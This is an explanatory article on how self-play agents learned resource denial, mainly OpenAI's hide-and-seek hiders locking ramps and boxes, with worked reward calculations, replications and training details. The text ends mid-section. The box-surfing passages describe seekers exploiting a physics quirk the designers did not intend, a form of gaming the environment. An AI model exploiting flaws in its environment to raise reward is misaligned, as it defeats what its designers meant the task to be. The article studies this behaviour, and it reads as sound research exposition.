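# Resource denial and locking strategies learned in competitive multi-agent self-play

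## What are self-play and resource denial?

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it compete against current or past copies of itself. A learning algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that tended to come before a win become more common, without anyone showing it good moves. Because the opponents are copies, they improve as the program does, and the game keeps getting harder. Programs that learned largely in this way have beaten the world's top-ranked Go player and a professional team at the video game Dota 2.

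Some such programs have learned to win through resource denial, which means making a tool, place or supply unavailable to an opponent, whether or not one uses it oneself. In the best-known case, OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) reported that hiders in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to lock away the ramps that seekers would have climbed, although no reward was attached to the ramps.

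### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical score. For example, suppose a robot is in a room with a key on the floor, and its charger is behind a door with a bad latch. On its first move, the robot either picks up the key or wanders about. On its second, it pushes the door, which always opens if the robot has the key and opens one time in five if it doesn't. The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and nothing otherwise.

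One run through both moves is an episode. The robot is the agent, and it chooses moves by following its policy, which *Part 1* of OpenAI's course on the subject defines as "a rule used by an agent to decide what actions to take". In current work the rule is usually a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training changes the network's internal numbers, called its parameters.

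The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Researchers often discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number a little below 1. How far below matters a good deal when an early move pays off late. Baker and colleagues set γ at 0.998, and their episodes lasted 240 time steps, so a reward at the very end still carried about 62 percent of its weight when seen from the start. For a robot with two moves we can ignore discounting.

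Suppose the robot begins by picking up the key half the time. Its average return is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6. This average is the value of the starting position, V. The average return after picking up the key, written Q, is 1. The difference between them, A = Q − V, is the advantage of an action: +0.4 for picking up the key and −0.4 for wandering. A policy gradient algorithm moves the parameters in the direction

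g = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s, ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest, and E is an average over many episodes. An update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. If the robot's policy is a logistic function of a single parameter and the step size is 1, one update raises the probability of picking up the key from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

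In practice the algorithm has to estimate these averages from play. One wander in five ends at the charger, and after such an episode the update makes wandering more likely. Luck of this kind averages out only over many episodes. Subtracting V helps reduce the noise it causes. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* proves that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the situation leaves the average gradient unchanged, since probabilities must sum to one and a push towards some actions is a push away from others. The noise falls if the quantity is a good estimate of the expected return. An action then earns credit only if things went better than expected afterwards, so it gets none for a reward that would have come anyway.

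Picking up the key is an instrumental behaviour, meaning it earns no reward itself but helps to bring about something that does. Whether a behaviour is instrumental depends on the reward, not on what the behaviour looks like. Baker and colleagues also built a single-agent test in which an agent had to find a box, lock it and return to where it started, and they gave a reward of 5 for the locking itself. In hide-and-seek they did not reward locking, so any locking that agents learned had to come from its effect on who could see whom.

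People who work with these systems commonly say that a policy is "trying" to maximise reward. OpenAI mentions this usage and uses it too. It is convenient, but the update calculated above only made one action more probable in one situation, which doesn't require the robot to have any idea what a key is for.

### Opponents that improve

As the robot learns to pick up the key every time, V rises towards 1 and the advantage of picking it up shrinks to zero, leaving the robot nothing more to learn in the room. Adding an opponent gives it more to learn. The simplest case is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Chess and Go are zero-sum, as is any contest in which the winner scores +1 and the loser −1. In such a game an agent can raise its own return by doing well or by making its opponent do badly, and the learning algorithm receives the same number either way.

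Self-play, in which a program supplies its own opponents, had an early success in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimated the likely result of any position. After each roll, the network scored every legal move and the program took the best one for whichever side was to play, so one network played both sides. Because its parameters started out random, the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. The only outside feedback was the result at the end of each game.

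The remaining problem is working out which moves deserve credit for a win, known as the temporal credit assignment problem. Tesauro's program used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts predictions, whereas a policy gradient directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. After each move, the program shifts its earlier estimates towards the latest one, and at the end of the game it shifts them towards the actual result. Over many games, wins and losses come to affect even its estimates for the opening. With only a plain description of the board, a network reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. The program came close to the best humans once Tesauro added features that encoded expert concepts. A late version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Experts abandoned an opening play that had been standard for about thirty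 years, partly because of the program's analysis.

Tesauro attributed some of the success to the dice, which kept producing new positions. In a game without chance, a program that plays only itself can settle into a narrow range of positions and a bad strategy that happens to work there. Earlier researchers had seen this in checkers and Go.

Two decades later, DeepMind made self-play famous with AlphaGo and its successors. These programs combine a network with a search through possible continuations. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network then learns from the resulting games. AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in 2017. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, AlphaGo first tried to capture stones quickly, as human beginners do, and only later learned to lay the groundwork for long-term plans.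 By 2019 self-play had also reached fast, complex video games such as Dota 2. Hide-and-seek came later, and the computer scientist Wojciech Jaśkowski told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in it. That seems fair for the learning algorithm. The novelty was in the environment, which contained loose objects that the agents could move, climb and lock.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) named the underlying process an autocurriculum, a series of ever-changing tasks that learning agents set one another by adapting to each other. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* illustrates the idea with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding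 a second player, whose white stones get in the way of the black ones, produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues call each task in an autocurriculum a challenge, meaning a change in how well one policy does relative to others.

The robot can show what such a change amounts to. Put it on the far side of the door, already at the charger, and put a rival in the room with the key. The robot scores +1 if the rival stays out and −1 if the rival gets in. It has no use for the key, but suppose it can reach through a hatch and drop the key down a drain before the rival moves. With the key gone, the rival has only the bad latch to rely on and gets in one time in five, which gives the robot an average return of 0.6. What dropping the key is worth depends on the rival:

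| How often the rival would take the key | Robot's return if it leaves the key | Gain from dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half the time | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Always | −1 | 1.6 |

Getting rid of the key is wasted effort if the rival has not discovered keys, but by far the better move if the rival has mastered them. The rules and the reward are the same in all three rows, and only the rival's skill differs.

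Such a series may not lead to progress. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to another, so learners that keep countering each other's latest choice cycle through the same three strategies. Something similar can happen in more complex games if a program forgets how to beat its earlier versions, because old strategies then work again. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play systems guard against this by playing against many varied past policies as well as the newest one. In their account, an autocurriculum can also arise without a zero-sum game, from the difficulty of holding a cooperating group together.

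### Use, denial, incapacitation and exploits

Resource denial is easy to confuse with other ways of gaining an edge. Imagine two cooks competing for a prize in one kitchen. If one of them takes the only blender to make soup, she has acquired a resource for use, and her rival's having to do without it is a side effect. If she is making a salad and locks the blender in a cupboard anyway, she has denied it to him. If she shuts him in the pantry, she has incapacitated him, which stops him from acting even if every tool is still on the counter. Now suppose a wiring mistake stops the contest clock whenever the fridge door is open, and she props the door open and keeps cooking. She has exploited a fault in the environment. In a simulated world, this is a physics exploit, a strategy that relies on the simulator behaving in a way its designers did not intend. A learning algorithm has no information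 about what the designers intended, so if an exploit raises the return, the algorithm reinforces it as it would any other move that does.

These behaviors are evidence of different things. An agent that gathers and uses tools shows that tools are useful, which is unsurprising. Denial is clearest when the agent has no use for the resource it removes, because it can then gain only through the opponent's loss. A physics exploit is evidence about the simulator at least as much as about the agent.

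Real cases often mix acquisition, denial and incapacitation. In backgammon, two checkers on a point (one of the triangles on the board) close it to the opponent. Tesauro observes that a player's 7 point is valuable early on both as a landing spot and as a block, so taking it combines acquisition and denial. Hitting a lone enemy checker sends it back to the far end of the board, and its owner can't move any other checker until it has re-entered. If every point of entry is closed, the owner loses the turn, so denying those points incapacitates the opponent. Tesauro's networks learned to hit checkers and build points within their first few thousand games, using only wins and losses as feedback.

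In a sense, outcome reward, meaning reward for the result of play rather than for the steps that led to it, was teaching backgammon programs to shut opponents out by the early 1990s. But backgammon makes this easy, because a roll allows about twenty legal moves on average, hitting and blocking are often among them, and a program that plays at random will stumble on both. An agent in a physical simulation has to combine many small pushes and turns to deny an opponent something, and none of them earns a reward at the time.

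The table shows that rewarding only the outcome can teach agents to control resources in a narrow sense. If removing a key raises the return, and the agent happens to try it often enough, training will favour removing the key. The table doesn't show whether agents find such moves when they take many steps and earn no reward along the way, or whether an agent that has found one has learned anything about resources in general. It may have learned only what to do with this key and this drain. The difference matters most for language-model agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line or email, because people give them tasks in environments that no game designer has restricted.

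## How did the hide-and-seek agents come to lock tools away?

Baker and colleagues found that hiders learned to lock ramps away after roughly 110 million games, shortly after seekers had learned to climb them. To do this, a hider has to find a ramp, drag it to where the seekers can't use it and lock it. It has to finish before the seekers can move, and it earns no reward at the time.

### The rules

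The game takes place in a square arena inside a physics simulator. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes (some long enough to make a good wall) and two ramps. The program generates a new layout of rooms and walls for each episode, which the agents cannot move.

Agents can move, turn, grab objects and lock them. An agent has to be close to an object and facing it to grab or lock it, and a grabbed object moves with the agent. Each agent acts independently, using its own observations and memory. OpenAI let each agent see only the objects that were in front of it and in its line of sight. A hider therefore has to look for the ramps, and its teammates don't tell it which hider should go to them.

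An episode lasts 240 steps. During the preparation phase, which is the first 96 steps (40 percent), the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Every seeker gets the opposite. The only other element of the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earn nothing for touching, moving or locking an object.

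Either team can lock a box or a ramp, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. The walls are fixed. Press accounts have often gotten these rules wrong. Quanta Magazine reported that only the hiders could lock objects and that agents could move walls. Thor Benson's 2019 article for Inverse also described the walls as movable, but it correctly described who controls the locks.

Lock ownership gives the preparation phase much of its value. Seekers cannot undo a hider's lock, so a ramp that a hider locks at step 50 stays locked until step 240 with nobody guarding it. If seekers could undo the lock, it would delay them only until they reached the ramp and released it. Seekers can also set locks that hiders cannot undo, but only after the hiders have had 96 steps alone with every loose object in the arena.

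### Six strategies

Baker and colleagues distinguish six strategies, each of which changed what the other team had to do in order to win.

| Strategy | Team that gained from it | Total episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | About 110 million |
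| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | About 458 million |

The figure for surf defence comes from Quanta Magazine, since Baker and colleagues don't give one. The magazine's figure for box surfing, almost 390 million, is a little higher than theirs.

At first the agents moved around aimlessly. Then the seekers learned to chase the hiders and keep them in view, and the hiders learned to run away. Boxes were little more than obstacles at this stage. A hider that runs out of sight must soon do so again, and running works less often as the seekers get better at chasing.

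Hiders learned to push boxes together, or up against the fixed walls, and then to lock them and stay inside. One such shelter could keep them hidden for the rest of the game. This was the first common use of the lock. The hiders locked the boxes to keep the shelter's walls in place, because a seeker that could drag one box aside would expose everyone behind it. Locking also kept the seekers from using the boxes, but it was not yet clearly resource denial, because the seekers had no use for them at that point.

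Seekers earned −1 at every step when the hiders were sealed in a fort, so getting better at chasing no longer helped. The ramps had been in the arena since the first episode, but seekers had little to gain from climbing them while the hiders were in the open. Seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to push a ramp to the edge of a fort, climb it and jump in.

The hiders learned to counter the ramps after only 10 million more episodes. During the preparation phase, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there. In some games, illustrated in Quanta Magazine, they brought the ramps inside the fort instead. Either way, this is a clear case of resource denial, since a hider sitting in a shelter has no use for a ramp. The hiders learned to do this only after the seekers had learned to use ramps, as the robot and key example would suggest, since getting rid of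 the key gave no advantage against a rival that ignored keys.

The hiders learned to lock tools away much faster than the seekers had learned to use them, plausibly because building forts had already taught the hiders to drag and lock objects. They only had to do the same to a different object in a different place, whereas the seekers had no earlier habit of using tools. The episode counts are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

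Locking a ramp stops it from moving, but agents can still climb it. The hiders had put the ramps far from the fort, which was enough protection for a long time. About 270 million episodes later, the seekers learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the arena to the fort. Riding works because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent grab and move a box while standing on it. The boxes were too tall to climb unaided, so the seekers still depended on the ramps that the hiders had locked. A seeker riding a box can also look over walls while it searches.

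Seekers need a ramp and an unlocked box to surf. The ramps could be climbed wherever they stood, so the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter. Even boxes that were not part of a wall were now worth locking. Locking has little downside for the hiders apart from the time it takes, because they can release their own locks whenever they want a box for building. But their time is limited, since they may have to deal with nine boxes and two ramps in 96 steps and still build the shelter.

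### A late game from start to finish

The following game shows how the agents' strategies combine once hiders have learned surf defence. Baker and colleagues describe this behaviour, but the number of agents and boxes and the exact timings are only illustrative.

Two hiders and two seekers start in an arena with five boxes and two ramps. The seekers can't move until step 97. One hider drags the nearer ramp to the edge of the play area, locks it, and goes back for the other. Meanwhile, its teammate locks each box where it stands, then unlocks the three it needs, pushes them one at a time into a corner to form a wall, and locks them again. The first hider has to return before the last box closes the gap. If it is still outside when the seekers can move, one of them will probably see it, and both hiders will then lose a point per step even though one is hidden.

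The seekers start to move at step 97. They reach the fort but can't see in, and they can't move the ramps or the boxes in the wall. A seeker can walk up a ramp, but the ramps are at the edge of the arena with nothing beside them to step onto, and the two boxes that the hiders left out of the wall are locked too. If nothing changes, the hiders collect +1 for each of the 144 remaining steps.

Suppose the hiders fail to lock one box. A seeker finds it, pushes it to a ramp, climbs onto the box and rides it to the fort, arriving at step 160. Each hider has earned 64 points by then, but loses 80 from step 161 to the end because the hiders are in view, and finishes with −16 instead of 144. The loss starts more than sixty steps after the preparation phase, when a hider could have prevented it by locking the box.

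### What the measurements show

Videos of selected games can mislead, so Baker and colleagues also kept statistics throughout three training runs, each with a different random seed (the number that determines a run's chance events). They recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of each were locked, both at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the episode. When fort building appeared, the agents moved and locked boxes much more during the preparation phase.

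Counting locks separately for the preparation phase was a good choice. Seekers can't act in that phase, so any lock in place when it ends must belong to a hider, whereas a count at the end of the episode may mix the work of both teams. But a count can't distinguish the locks' purposes, since a box that holds up a wall counts the same as one locked to prevent surfing. The order in which strategies appeared supports reading the later locks as denial, as do the games themselves, in which hiders locked ramps in places where they served no purpose in the shelter.

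Hiders on the same team also came to divide the work. According to TechCrunch's account, which the World Economic Forum (2019) republished, there often wasn't enough time for both hiders to look for ramps, so one built the fort while the other dealt with the ramps. The evidence for this comes from watching the games. Counting locks would not show whether the hiders divided the work, because two hiders that ignored each other would probably still lock more boxes than one.

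The hiders' reward was still falling after surf defence appeared. Because the two teams' rewards for visibility are exact opposites, the seekers were still gaining ground even though the hiders had found the appropriate reply. The episode counts in the table therefore show when a strategy appeared in play, not when it began to win. More strategies might have followed the six that the researchers had identified when they stopped, since the falling reward gives no sign that the contest had settled down.

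### Which stages came as a surprise

The researchers had expected agents to run, chase and build forts, and according to Quanta Magazine none of the first four strategies surprised them. They thought the sequence would end with ramp defence and had not expected box surfing or the defence against it. Bowen Baker, who led the work, told Benson that the team was "probably the most surprised" by surfing, and OpenAI referred in its announcement to strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

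Locking the ramps, the best-known case of resource denial, was among the expected results. OpenAI had supplied two ramps, a lock that opponents can't release, and a head start in which to use it. Someone who knew this could guess what a good hider would do. The agents had to discover which objects were worth locking, and when, but they did not have to invent the idea of putting a tool permanently out of an opponent's reach, because a single action did that.

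Surf defence is a somewhat stronger case. Nobody had planned for seekers to ride boxes, so nobody had designed the lock to protect against it. Hiders learned to use the lock this way after box surfing arose during training, locking boxes they weren't using as well as ramps. But they had been locking boxes since their first forts, so what changed was how many they locked and how early.

### Later runs of the same game

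Other researchers have since reproduced the earlier part of the sequence, which strengthens the evidence for a much-cited result that had rested on only three random seeds from one laboratory. *SRL* (2023), a paper about software for large-scale reinforcement learning, describes a run with the same environment, network design and training settings. The agents again progressed from running and chasing to locking boxes, then using ramps, then locking ramps. With the new software, they learned to lock ramps up to five times as fast as with the original. The check is not fully independent, since Yi Wu was an author of both papers, but the later team had to use different software because OpenAI had never released its training system.

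The same team then doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the episode, so hiders had to search a larger area for ramps in the same 96 steps. The hiders still learned to lock the ramps, but it took almost twice as long with the same computing power. Ramp defence therefore doesn't depend on the ramps being within easy reach. The experiments in *SRL* stop at ramp locking, so they provide no second observation of box surfing or surf defence.

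A much smaller version of the game produces a similar progression. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses two hiders and one seeker in an arena with one box, one ramp and a single room with a door. All the agents can see everything, including whether the box and the ramp are locked. Four strategies emerged, including the seeker's use of the ramp to get into the room. The early part of the sequence therefore does not seem to require many objects or the need to search for them. Surfing did not emerge, which makes sense because hiders that block the only doorway with the only box leave the seeker nothing to ride on.

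*AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent study to return to the game, changes the learner rather than the arena. Its players are agents built on a pretrained model, which has general knowledge of objects, tools and space before its first game. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Both see only first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After every five games, each side reviews what went wrong and adds written lessons to an initially empty collection of notes, which it consults in later rounds.

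Hiders in this version were building shelters out of panels by the fourth round, and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by the tenth. At five games a round, the seekers needed at most fifty games to reach a strategy that took OpenAI's agents about 100 million. *AgentGarten* rightly warns against treating this as a ratio of efficiency. OpenAI's agents began with random parameters and had to learn to move before they could learn what a ramp was for, although they received the exact positions of the objects they could see. The pretrained agents had probably met similar ideas many times in text, and had to work out how to carry them out.

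In light of this comparison, the original episode counts should be read as measuring how long agents take to stumble on a strategy from scratch, with a particular algorithm and a reward that arrives late. They are little evidence of how hard the strategy is for an agent that already knows what ramps are for. The milestones in *AgentGarten* end with seekers using ramps, one step before OpenAI's hiders began to lock the ramps away.

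## Why did a reward for staying hidden produce locking, and what did it take?

Locking a ramp takes time and earns the hiders no immediate reward. It can still raise their score, because seekers without a ramp have fewer ways into a fort, and hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game apart from the penalty for straying. The hiders benefit only if the seekers would otherwise have used the ramp, so they couldn't learn to lock ramps for this reason until the seekers could climb them. Even then, OpenAI's agents learned it only with varied arenas, very large batches of games and a training aid that was given information about the whole arena.

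### Taking options away from the seekers

We can start with what the hiders can guarantee themselves against seekers who play as well as possible. For each hider strategy h, find the seeker strategy s that does it the most damage. Then pick the h whose worst case is best:

G = max over h of [ min over s of U(h, s) ]

Here U(h, s) is the hiders' average return when h plays against s. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* defines the value of a position in a two-player zero-sum game the same way.

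Now suppose that some seeker strategies become impossible, such as all those that involve climbing into the fort. For any given h, the seekers must choose their most damaging reply from a shorter list, so the best reply left does no more damage than the old one and may do less. The minimum therefore can't fall for any h, which means that G, the maximum over all h, either rises or stays the same.

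The last step depends on the game being zero-sum. If the hiders could also benefit from something the seekers did with a ramp, taking the ramp away might lower both teams' rewards.

The argument also leaves out the time that removal takes. In hide-and-seek, the hiders have to lock the ramps during preparation time that they could have spent on the fort. Locking the ramps therefore shortens their own list of strategies too, and a shorter list for the hiders can only lower G. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

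In an invented but plausible example, the scored phase lasts 144 steps, so a fort that holds earns each hider +144. If a seeker climbs in after 50 steps, each hider scores 50 − 94 = −44. Locking the ramps takes time, and in this example the delay keeps the hiders from finishing the fort in one game out of ten. They then spend the whole scored phase in view and score −144 each. Locking therefore earns each hider an average of 0.9 × 144 − 0.1 × 144 = 115.2.

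| | Seekers stay on the ground | Seekers bring a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders only build a fort | 144 | −44 |
| Hiders lock the ramps, then build | 115.2 | 115.2 |

Hiders that lock the ramps can guarantee 115.2, but those that leave them alone can guarantee only −44. A player who knew these figures and expected perfect opponents would lock the ramps in the first game.

### When locking starts to pay

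OpenAI's hiders didn't prepare for perfect opponents. Their training raised their average return against the seekers they actually met, which for the first 100 million episodes could barely use a ramp. Let q be the share of games in which the seekers would breach an unprotected fort. A hider that only builds then earns

144(1 − q) − 44q = 144 − 188q

which equals 115.2 when q is about 15 percent. Below that, locking is a mistake. If the seekers never climb, a hider that locks the ramps gives up 28.8 points a game on average, and the algorithm makes locking rarer whenever the hiders happen to try it. If the seekers breach every fort, locking gains 159.2 points.

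The robot in the earlier example could drop the key down a drain at no cost, so it gained from doing so as soon as its rival used keys at all. A cost creates a threshold, and the threshold depends on how skilled both teams are. If locking ruins the fort in a fraction f of games, and a successful seeker needs b scored steps to get in, locking pays when

q > f / (1 − b/144)

With f = 0.1 and b = 50, this gives the 15 percent above. If hiders ruin half their forts by locking, q must exceed 77 percent before locking is worthwhile. If they ruin more than about 65 percent, locking is never worthwhile, however well the seekers climb. The threshold also rises when seekers are slow, because a breach near the end of a game loses the hiders little reward. If seekers take 120 steps to get in, they must succeed in 60 percent of games for locking to be worthwhile.

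This fits the order in which OpenAI's agents learned, since the hiders had plenty of practice building forts before the seekers could climb. Nobody measured f, b or q in those runs, so the calculation explains the order of events but doesn't predict the episode counts.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* reports that hiders in its smaller arena averaged about −20 per episode while they were running away and 30 once they could build a fort. Their average fell to 25 when the seeker learned to use the ramp, then rose to 40 after they learned to take the ramp away. The hiders learned this response after losing only 5 points, which suggests a low threshold. Removing the ramp should only have restored the average to 30, its level before the seeker could climb, so the hiders had presumably also become better at blocking the doorway.

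The table doesn't account for seekers forgetting how to climb ramps. Once the hiders always lock the ramps, seekers earn the same reward whether or not they look for one, so training no longer rewards the skill. If they forgot it and q fell below 15 percent, the hiders would do better to stop locking. The two teams could then cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, unless the hiders also played against older seekers that still climbed. OpenAI's hiders seem to have avoided this problem, since they were still locking ramps when the seekers learned to surf.

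### Getting credit to the preparation phase

The hiders do their locking in the first 96 steps, before anyone can score. The discount factor of 0.998 leaves most of the later reward intact. At step 50, a fort that will hold for all 144 scored steps is still worth about 114 points. The difficulty is working out which of a hider's many actions in those first 96 steps led to the reward.

Baker and colleagues handled this with a critic, a network that learns to predict the return to be expected from the current position. After each step, the algorithm calculates how much better or worse things look than they did a moment earlier:

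δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction for the position at that step, and γ is the discount factor. The advantage of an action is then its own δ plus a fading share of the ones that follow:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Baker and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so γλ is about 0.948 and the weight halves every 13 steps. A smaller λ would further reduce the effect of luck later in the game, but would make the algorithm depend more on the critic being right.

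Suppose a hider locks a ramp at step 50 and the critic hasn't yet learned that ramps matter. Its prediction doesn't change, so δ₅₀ is close to zero. The benefit appears only at step 147, when a seeker that would have climbed into the fort fails to do so. That is 97 steps later, so the weight on δ₁₄₇ is only 0.6 percent. Even a positive prediction error of 100 points would add only about 0.6 to the advantage of locking the ramp, and chance events elsewhere in the game can easily outweigh that.

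The critic can learn the connection without knowing which action caused what. Over many games, positions with locked ramps tend to lead to higher returns, so its predictions for those positions rise. Suppose it comes to predict 60 points when the ramp is loose and 75 when it is locked. A hider that locks the ramp at step 50 then gets

δ₅₀ = 0 + 0.998 × 75 − 60 = 14.85

straight away, 47 steps before anyone scores. As locking becomes more common, the critic's predictions also rise for positions in which a hider is still dragging the ramp to the edge. In this way credit works its way back from the locked ramp to the first steps towards it.

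For this to work, the critic needs information about where the ramps are. A hider sealed inside a fort can't see them, but OpenAI notes that during training the critic could use "privileged information about obscured objects and other agents". The agents can't use this information when they act, because the policy chooses their actions and the critic only helps to adjust the policy afterwards.

Baker and colleagues also tried a critic that received only the agent's own observations. With the same computing power, training stalled in the early stages, before the agents began using ramps. More computing power might have made up for the missing information. The reward was identical in both versions, but only the version with the better-informed critic reached resource denial.

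### Finding the right moves at all

A policy gradient can reinforce only what an agent has tried. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* illustrates this problem with a chain of rock-paper-scissors rounds. Player one earns a point only if she wins every round, and the game ends as soon as she doesn't win one. If both players choose at random, she wins ten rounds in a row about once in 59,000 games. A learner that can start in the last round, work out what that round is worth and then move back one round at a time needs only several hundred samples. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of tripling with each added round.

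Locking a ramp away also takes a sequence of steps, but the hiders already did several of them often when building forts. The hiders may also have benefited from the seekers' practice at dragging ramps, because all the agents in OpenAI's main runs shared one set of network parameters. Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate parameters still went through all six stages, but needed more episodes.

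Random layouts shorten the chain further. In some games, a ramp happens to start next to a wall, and a seeker only has to push it a little and climb. In others, a room has a single gap that a hider can close with one box. An agent can learn the last steps of a chain in these easy games and the first steps in harder ones.

Baker and colleagues tested how much the variety of training games mattered by reducing it. Agents trained on the full range of layouts, team sizes and box shapes went through six stages. They still reached all six after the first reduction, but further reductions lowered the number, eventually to two. The researchers traced the failures to fort building. Hiders first learned to build forts in games with two hiders and two seekers, where a teammate could help and they needed shelter more. Long boxes also made forts easier to build, since one can close a wide opening. Without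 enough variety, hiders sometimes settled for a cruder defense, such as carrying a box around as a shield.

If hiders never build forts, seekers have no reason to climb, and hiders then have no reason to lock the ramps. A failure at the second stage therefore prevents resource denial at the fourth, even if the ramps, the locks and the reward are all still there.

Agents need fewer samples when their starting positions are chosen deliberately rather than at random. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* stored positions from earlier games and started 70 percent of new games from one of them. It favoured positions where the value predictions were changing quickly or differed from one another. While the hiders were learning to build forts, many games began with them already inside the room, and while the seeker was learning to use the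 ramp, many began with it close to a wall. The agents learned ramp defence with half as many samples as in ordinary self-play. Since the reward was the same, a good part of the samples in ordinary self-play must be used up waiting for useful situations to arise.

### How much practice it took

OpenAI's standard network had 1.6 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Baker and colleagues report that it reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, which took 34 hours. The strategy first appeared earlier, after roughly 110 million episodes. The reported figure is presumably higher because the measurement required the agents to use the strategy consistently.

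The amount of experience behind each update also mattered. The algorithm collects a batch of play, averages over it and then adjusts the network. Baker and colleagues' standard batch was 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive steps, which is 640,000 steps, or about 2,700 complete games (episodes) from one agent's point of view. With batches of 32,000 chunks, training took more clock time but about the same number of episodes. With 16,000 or 8,000, OpenAI reports that the agents did not reach ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", so they might have reached it with more training.

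One possible explanation is that useful examples of locking are rare. Suppose that in one game in a thousand, a hider locks a ramp that a seeker would have used. A batch of 32,000 chunks covers the equivalent of about 1,300 games and will usually contain an example or two. A batch of 8,000 covers about 330, so most updates would contain no example and would change the policy based only on the other games.

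The sharp cut-off is harder to explain. Halving a batch increases the noise in the average by only about 40 percent, yet training worked with a batch size of 32,000 and failed with 16,000. Self-play may amplify the difference. If a noisy update makes the seekers worse at climbing, q can fall back below the threshold, and the next updates will then train the hiders not to lock. OpenAI didn't test this explanation.

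*SRL* supports the finding that small batches are not enough. Its team describes a batch of 320,000 steps, equal to OpenAI's 32,000 chunks, as necessary for the sequence to appear, and could not get other publicly available training software to handle the load. The team's own software also needed fewer steps of play than OpenAI's to reach ramp locking, even though the algorithm and settings were the same. The team attributes this partly to fresher data, because a learner that receives games slowly trains on games played by an outdated policy. Some of the 132 million episodes may therefore reflect OpenAI's engineering rather than the difficulty of the strategy.

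When the *SRL* team doubled the hardware for training in the double-sized arena, agents learned ramp locking in half the time if ordinary processors ran their networks. That run used more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 high-end graphics chips. Doubling the hardware made little difference when graphics chips ran the networks.

Simulation has become much faster. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes a rebuilt hide-and-seek environment that runs at over 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics chip. At that rate, 31.7 billion steps would take less than five hours, not counting the time for learning.

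### Changing the locks

In the standard game, a hider can unlock anything its teammate has locked. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own lock instead, the agents needed far more episodes to learn. Reducing the minimum number of long boxes had a similar effect. The researchers don't explain why individual locks slowed learning, but a likely reason is that beginners lock boxes in bad places. If a teammate can't unlock a badly placed box, it may stay in the way for the rest of the game, so locking will seem harmful on average.

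OpenAI also built a simpler arena, with a room in one corner, where the agents could not lock ramps. The hiders dragged the ramp into the room before the seekers could move, then closed the room off with boxes. The seekers could not get in because the ramp they needed was inside.

In the corner-room arena, no single action puts a ramp permanently out of reach, but hiders trained with the same kind of reward learned to do it by dragging the ramp into a room they could close. The ramp lock in the main experiment was therefore evidently convenient but not necessary, which weakens the objection that OpenAI practically gave the hiders their strategy by including a lock that opponents can't release. The designers still supplied the movable ramp and the closable room, and dragging a ramp indoors is not a large step for agents that already drag boxes to doorways.

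In the later version of this arena, from *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, agents can lock the ramp. The hiders there either moved the ramp into the room or pushed it far from the wall and locked it.

### Curiosity in place of an opponent

Baker and colleagues tested whether agents would learn to use objects without competition if they were given enough encouragement to explore. They trained agents in the same kind of environment but rewarded them for novelty instead.

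They used two methods. Count-based exploration counts the agent's visits to each state and gives larger rewards for rarely visited ones. A common formula gives a reward of 1/√N for a state visited N times, which is 0.5 on the fourth visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Random network distillation avoids counting, which becomes impractical when nearly every observation is unique. It trains one network to predict the output of another with fixed random parameters. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks with repetition, so it can serve as the reward.

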